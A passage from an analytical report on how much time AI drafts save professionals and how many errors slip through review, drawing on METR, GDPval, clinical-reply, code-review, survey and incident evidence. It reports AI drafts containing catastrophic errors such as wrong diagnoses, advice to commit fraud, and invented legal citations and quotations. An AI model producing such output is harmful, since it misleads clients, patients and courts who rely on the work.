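Lijo also re-analysed the main result and found that the size of the slowdown depends on what one averages. Suppose a housing analyst writes two briefs. With AI, the short one takes 15 minutes instead of 10, and the long one takes 90 minutes instead of 120. The typical change per brief, measured by the geometric mean, is a 6% increase. But total working time, which is what matters to a manager who pays for hours, falls by 19%, from 130 minutes to 105.

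| Measure, from METR's 246 tasks | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change per task | +19% | +23% |
| Change in total hours | +24% | +34% |

Both measures show a slowdown in METR's data. The total time rose more than the typical task time, mainly because times varied more when developers could use AI, and a few very long tasks affect the total more. The adjustment matters because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be longer by the developers' forecasts, averaging 116 minutes compared with 106 for the other tasks.

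The 19% estimate is quite uncertain because the study had so few developers. Becker and colleagues report an interval of about 2% to 39%. Lijo's method for small samples gives −0.2% to 42%, which just includes no effect.

The data also can't show on how many tasks AI helped. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%, because very different combinations of gains and losses would produce the same two sets of times. An average slowdown therefore doesn't mean that a developer should avoid AI on every task.

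Lijo reports that in METR's follow-up in late 2025, the developers who returned from the first trial now took less time with AI, by 18% for a typical task and 25% in total hours. Only nine developers returned, and METR warned of a selection problem. Such a trial needs people who are willing to do some tasks without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, or hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, the trial will underestimate the time saved. This problem is likely to grow as the tools improve.

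### Review, then redo

Another approach is to time the parts of the work separately and calculate how much time the combination would save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The benchmark doesn't include observations of people working with the AI's drafts.

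In the simplest workflow, an expert asks the AI for a draft and reviews it. If it is better than the expert's own work would have been, the expert uses it, and otherwise does the whole task by hand. If M is the time the AI takes, R the time for review, H the time by hand and w the AI's win rate, the expected time is

$$E[T]=M+R+(1-w)H$$

The tasks took an expert 404 minutes on average, by the experts' own estimates, and reviewing a draft took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per draft and won 39% of the comparisons. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the task for the other 61%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excludes the time spent on review and any work after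 it.

In this workflow, reviewing a draft takes over a quarter of the time needed to do the task, so the AI has to win about 28% of comparisons before using it saves time. GPT-4o won only 12.5%. An expert who used it would have worked at 0.87 times the usual speed, and at less than half the usual speed if they kept asking for new drafts until one was good enough.

The largest assumption is that the expert learns nothing from a failed draft and repairs nothing in it. People rarely have to start over when a draft is partly correct, so Lijo also calculates an upper limit by assuming that repairs take no time. The table adds an intermediate case in which repairing a failed draft takes a quarter as long as doing the task by hand.

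| What the expert does with a failed GPT-5 draft | Minutes per task | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Redoes the task by hand | 360 | 1.12 times |
| Asks for new drafts until one passes | 291 | 1.39 times |
| Repairs it in a quarter of the time by hand | 175 | 2.3 times |
| Repairs it in no time | 113.5 | 3.56 times |

The time people take to repair a draft therefore affects the result much more than whether they ask for a second one, and GDPval doesn't measure it. The second row is probably too optimistic in one respect, because it applies the average win rate to every task. The model fails some tasks almost every time, and an expert who kept asking for new drafts of those would waste hours. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts would also improve their prompts and review later drafts faster.

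GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models should fail less often, which would move the result closer to the upper limit. Even a perfect AI that produced its drafts instantly could make the expert only 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109) if the expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing every draft. The 109 minutes is a proxy for review time, taken from how long graders took when they first compared work on a task. Actual review may take longer if the expert looks up every figure in a long report, or less time if the expert knows the client.

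### How serious the failures were

The formula also sets a high standard, since it counts every draft that doesn't beat the expert's work as a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to grade the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic", for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought the AI's work was better. In the remaining ratings, nearly half, the draft was usable but weaker than the expert's version.

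If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, at most 18% of all drafts (29% of 61%) would need redoing, and the expert would work at least 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12 times. The AI is the same, so the extra speed comes from accepting weaker work. Any claim about time saved therefore depends on the standard the finished work has to meet.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer always recognises a failed draft. This is unlikely, since GDPval's graders agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, although many of their disagreements were probably about taste. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis leaves out the harm done by catastrophic mistakes. The 1.12-fold gain saves about 44 minutes per task. If reviewers passed one catastrophic draft in 500, and experts working alone never made such mistakes, the gain would disappear once each mistake did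 harm equivalent to more than about 370 hours of work, as a wrong diagnosis easily could.

### What each trial could miss

Lijo also lists a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for reasoning. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many wrong decisions it prevents, which an average score doesn't show.

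Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. Dell'Acqua and colleagues summarise a study of law-school exams by Choi and Schwarcz (2024) as finding that AI greatly helped the weakest students, while the strongest did worse with it. The average could therefore mislead a law firm that hires only the strongest students.

| Trial | Measure of the finished work | Errors it could miss |
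|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang, writing | Average grade | False facts in well-written text |
| Copilot, web server | Success on visible tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shoe tasks | Average grade | False claims behind a good idea |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, brand case | Share of wrong recommendations | Errors in the supporting analysis |
| Becker and colleagues, software projects | Time for corrections after review | Faults that the reviewer overlooked |
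| Goh and colleagues, physicians | Average reasoning score | How many decisions were wrong |
| GDPval | None; graders compared the AI's unedited drafts | Any error that a reviewer would pass |

Of these trials, only the brand case produced error rates for people with and without AI, so Lijo could calculate a break-even error cost only for that trial. Even there, the researchers gave each answer a single verdict. None of the trials measured how often people caught errors in the AI's drafts, made needless changes, or tried to fix an error and failed, so they can't show whether people lost time by checking too much or left errors by checking too little.

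Lijo's own 2026 experiment did audit every figure in the finished work, but it used AI systems instead of people. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, drafted briefs for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review, and Lijo compared these with briefs Sonnet wrote alone. Neither method left an error in any of 20 briefs, so the combination had no measured benefit in this test, and it cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as Sonnet alone. However, 20 briefs without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

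Audited trials with people will need to be large if errors are rare. Suppose that housing analysts leave an error in 4% of briefs without AI and in 8% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 550 briefs in each group, and more if each analyst wrote several, because one person tends to repeat the same mistakes. About 125 consultants in each group were enough in the brand case only because the differences were so large. Measuring time saved can require trials just as large. Lijo estimates that a trial with tasks as varied as METR's would need about 1,350 tasks to detect a 10% difference in working time.

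## Evidence from workplaces: logs, repositories, surveys and incidents

When errors are rare, a trial needs hundreds of documents, and few researchers have the resources to audit that many. Workplaces already produce thousands of AI drafts and keep records of them, but few of these records show whether a draft was correct.

### The drafts that clinicians used

Chen and colleagues took their drafts from the patient portal of Stanford Health Care, where an AI system drafts a reply to each patient's message and a clinician decides whether to use it. They ran 1,570 drafts from late 2024 and early 2025 through the version of their AI checker that could see similar past replies.

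| | Used drafts | Unused drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 132 | 1,438 |
| Errors the checker found | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Clinicians tended to select the better drafts to use, but this isn't evidence that they repaired them, because the checker counted errors before anyone edited the drafts. The hospital's archive also holds the replies that clinicians sent, and comparing these with the drafts would show how many errors the clinicians removed.

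Even clinicians' choice of which drafts to use may depend little on spotting errors. If the AI system makes fewer mistakes on simple questions, and clinicians prefer to use drafts for those, the drafts they use will contain fewer errors even if they read them carelessly.

The checker found an error in 307 of the 1,570 drafts, so at least 1,131 of the unused drafts had no error that it could detect. This suggests widespread underreliance, although some clinicians may never have looked at their drafts, and a clinician who can type a two-line answer faster than they can read a draft has a good reason to ignore it.

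The checker's counts are also rough. On the 100 drafts that a physician labelled too, the physician hadn't given 56% of the checker's error labels, and the checker missed 42% of the physician's. There were more than three errors per faulty draft, so the 36 errors in used drafts may come from only about a dozen drafts.

Used drafts had fewer obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer, the wrong patient's name or a lack of empathy. A few subtler faults were slightly more common in them, including failure to refer an urgent problem (up 1.1 percentage points) and missing advice about when to seek further help (up 0.4 points). Chen and colleagues had expected people to miss errors of this kind. The pattern fits the experiments in which people overlooked omissions, but each increase amounts to at most one or two extra errors, far too few to confirm the pattern.

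### Twice as many code changes, with less human review

Software companies keep better records, because programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

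| | Before | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not account for all of the increase. He et al. attributed about a 1.46-fold increase to AI when they compared developers only with coworkers in the same month. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

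The percentages understate the change in review, because the company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 before. On that scale, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, and the number without a written human comment rose from about 61 to about 245. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

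By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. These were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other work in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. So reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI code less carefully than other code, though they had more work to review overall.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal human review, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people who often skip review caused most of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below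 30%, or to 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Pull requests from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers looked hardest at the changes most likely to be wrong. However, the changes may have been small, and a maintainer can read a change carefully without recording a review.

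### What a flat revert rate can hide

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. One might expect that share to rise if less human review had let many more serious faults through.

A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, though, and people may notice fewer faults when they read less of the code. The following invented figures show how a flat rate could arise.

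| Per 100 changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious fault | 4 | 8 |
| Share of these that someone notices and reverts | 50% | 25% |
| Reverts | 2 | 2 |
| Faults left in the code | 2 | 6 |

The revert rate is 2% in both columns, while the residual faults triple.

Reverting also discards a whole change, so the revert rate is a whole-output measure. When a change is mostly right, developers will often keep it and repair the faulty part with a bug fix. Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that within two weeks of an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is only weakly reassuring, because it leaves out fixes by colleagues and faults that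 take longer to appear. The error in the charity's grant calculations, where one program still treats weekly rents as monthly, might not be noticed until the next funding round.

Rates and totals can also move in opposite directions. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, but pull requests rose faster, so reverts per pull request fell. A customer affected by every faulty change that reaches the product would still have encountered more of them.

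He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which is about as much as the evidence supports. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. To find out how many errors remained, the company would have to audit a random sample of merged changes from before and after.

### Faults that stay in the code

Researchers can look for some residual faults directly with static analysis, which scans code without running it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned public projects before and after each of 302,579 commits (recorded sets of changes) that carried an AI tool's signature. They then checked whether each new issue was still in the project's latest version. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue.

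Of the 464,900 trackable issues, 22.7% remained in the code. This is one of the few large counts of faults that remain after the handover, but most of them are minor. "Code smells" made up 89% of the issues introduced. These are flaws, such as an unused variable, that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6% of the issues could make a program fail, and 5% were security risks. The issues that could cause failures came from only 1,650 commits, or about one in 180.

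An AI agent added a line to Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

The other 77% of issues weren't necessarily repaired. Liu and colleagues count an issue as gone if they can no longer find it, which also happens when someone deletes the feature it belonged to. When two of them checked a sample by hand, they found that the software had missed about a fifth of the issues that were still present.

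Old issues were about as likely to survive as new ones, with 22.8% of those introduced more than nine months earlier still present, compared with 21.3% of those from the last three months. If maintainers were steadily clearing a backlog, fewer of the old issues should remain. People may fix most issues either soon after they appear or not at all, although the older commits also came from older tools and different projects.

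Static analysis can't detect well-formed code that does the wrong thing. It would flag an undefined variable, but not a rule that tests for "more than £1,000" when the charity meant "at least £1,000". Liu and colleagues also don't report how many issues human-written code contains, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI made the projects worse.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 matched projects that hadn't. After adoption, static-analysis warnings rose by about 30% relative to the comparison projects, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by about 42%. Both increases lasted. Projects also added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain in speed disappeared after two months.

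These estimates adjust for the size of each project, so the extra warnings don't come from having more code alone. A warning marks only a possible fault, and complicated code may work perfectly. The comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, which would make the measured effect smaller. Half the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to a company with professional reviewers. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

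*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), an earlier study, measured repair more directly. It compared projects in programming languages that GitHub Copilot supported at its launch with projects in other languages. The supported projects added 17.7% more lines of code, and their pull requests needed more rework. The study treats rework as a sign of poorer submissions, but rework also shows that reviewers were catching problems. A project would therefore score better on this measure if its reviewers stopped reading the submissions.

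### More code than releases

A team that can't review everything it writes can review less, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, or release less than it writes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a pattern that fits the second response. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, whose first use of AI tools they could date, with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

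Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before with new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort needed to review and release it. Suppose that code (X) and human effort (H) both equal 1 before AI and matter equally. The next stage then produces

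$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The weights are equal for simplicity, but any weights would cap the gain, much as checking time limits the gain from a faster chatbot in Lijo's model.

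The data don't show that developers spent the missing time on checking. Agents may commit their work more often than people do without producing more to release, and some developers may have no reason to publish more versions. The study also provides little evidence about errors, because it measures quality only by how much people use the finished software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

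### Surveys of time spent on corrections

Office work rarely leaves records as detailed as a code repository's, so estimates of the burden of residual errors there come mostly from surveys. The best-known survey introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells workplace coaching, ran it with Stanford's Social Media Lab and published it in Harvard Business Review in September 2025. Of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each instance took almost two hours to deal with.

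In the cost models, those two hours would be an estimate of c, the later cost of a missed error, and someone other than the sender spends them. The survey is useful because most trials ignore this cost. But it has no matching figure for the time senders saved, so we can't tell whether using the drafts was worthwhile overall.

These numbers are uncertain. Recipients often have to guess whether AI wrote something, and they may be more likely to blame AI when the work is bad. Colleagues also sent one another careless work before chatbots existed, and without a count of that earlier work, nobody knows how much of the two hours is new. METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

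Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, concluded in a later survey, published in January 2026, that nearly 40% of the time saved with AI was lost to correcting, rewriting and checking the output. Calling all of this a loss is misleading, because checking can save more time than it takes. Someone who sends every draft unread would report no lost time, whereas the housing analyst spends 12 minutes checking a brief and avoids ten hours of trouble.

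Both companies sell products to employers who worry about getting too little from AI, which gives the companies a reason to publish large numbers. The answers could still be true, but neither survey included an audit of the work that respondents described.

### Incidents and the missing denominator

Incidents are better documented than survey answers because someone has usually checked the finished work. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief in 2023 citing six cases that an LLM had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of hundreds of court decisions about invented material.

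Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government resembles a partly correct draft. The government's employment department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After publication, an academic noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. A scorer might therefore rate the whole report as sound advice with faulty citations or as a failure, depending on how much weight they give the invented quotation.

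These cases show that errors left in AI drafts get past professionals whose reputations depend on accuracy. They also overrepresent errors that are easy to confirm. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check. A brief that cites a real case but slightly misstates its holding, or a report with a plausible figure from the wrong year, is much less likely to make the news.

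Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count cases of overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They used three language models to classify all 1,339 entries by title and description, and counted the 147 (11%) that all three labelled as overreliance. The count covers every kind of AI system since 2015, not only chatbots, and includes people who followed bad advice as well as people who edited drafts.

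One of the researchers also classified 100 entries by hand without seeing the models' answers. This person judged that about 30% of the entries the models had labelled as overreliance were not overreliance, and that about 17% of the entries the models had not labelled that way were. Applied to the entire database, those rates would give roughly 310 cases instead of 147. That estimate is also rough, because it depends on one person's judgement and because the sample was supposed to contain 50 entries of each kind, whereas the published accuracy figures imply 37 and 63. Ibrahim and colleagues sensibly use the labels only to describe broad trends.

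A perfect count still wouldn't give an error rate. The number of reported incidents is roughly

$$\text{incidents}=N\times e\times d\times r$$

where N is the number of finished documents that people made from AI drafts, e the share with a harmful residual error, d the chance that someone discovers the error, and r the chance that they report it. Only the product is known. If reported incidents double while the use of AI grows fivefold, the error rate has fallen by 60%, provided that discovery and reporting haven't changed. If journalists and judges have also become twice as likely to look for such errors, it has fallen by 80%.

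A court could estimate how often filings cite invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If it found invented cases in 3 of 1,000 filings, the true share would probably lie between about 0.06% and 0.9%. Even that small audit would give a better estimate than a much longer list of law firms caught citing invented cases.
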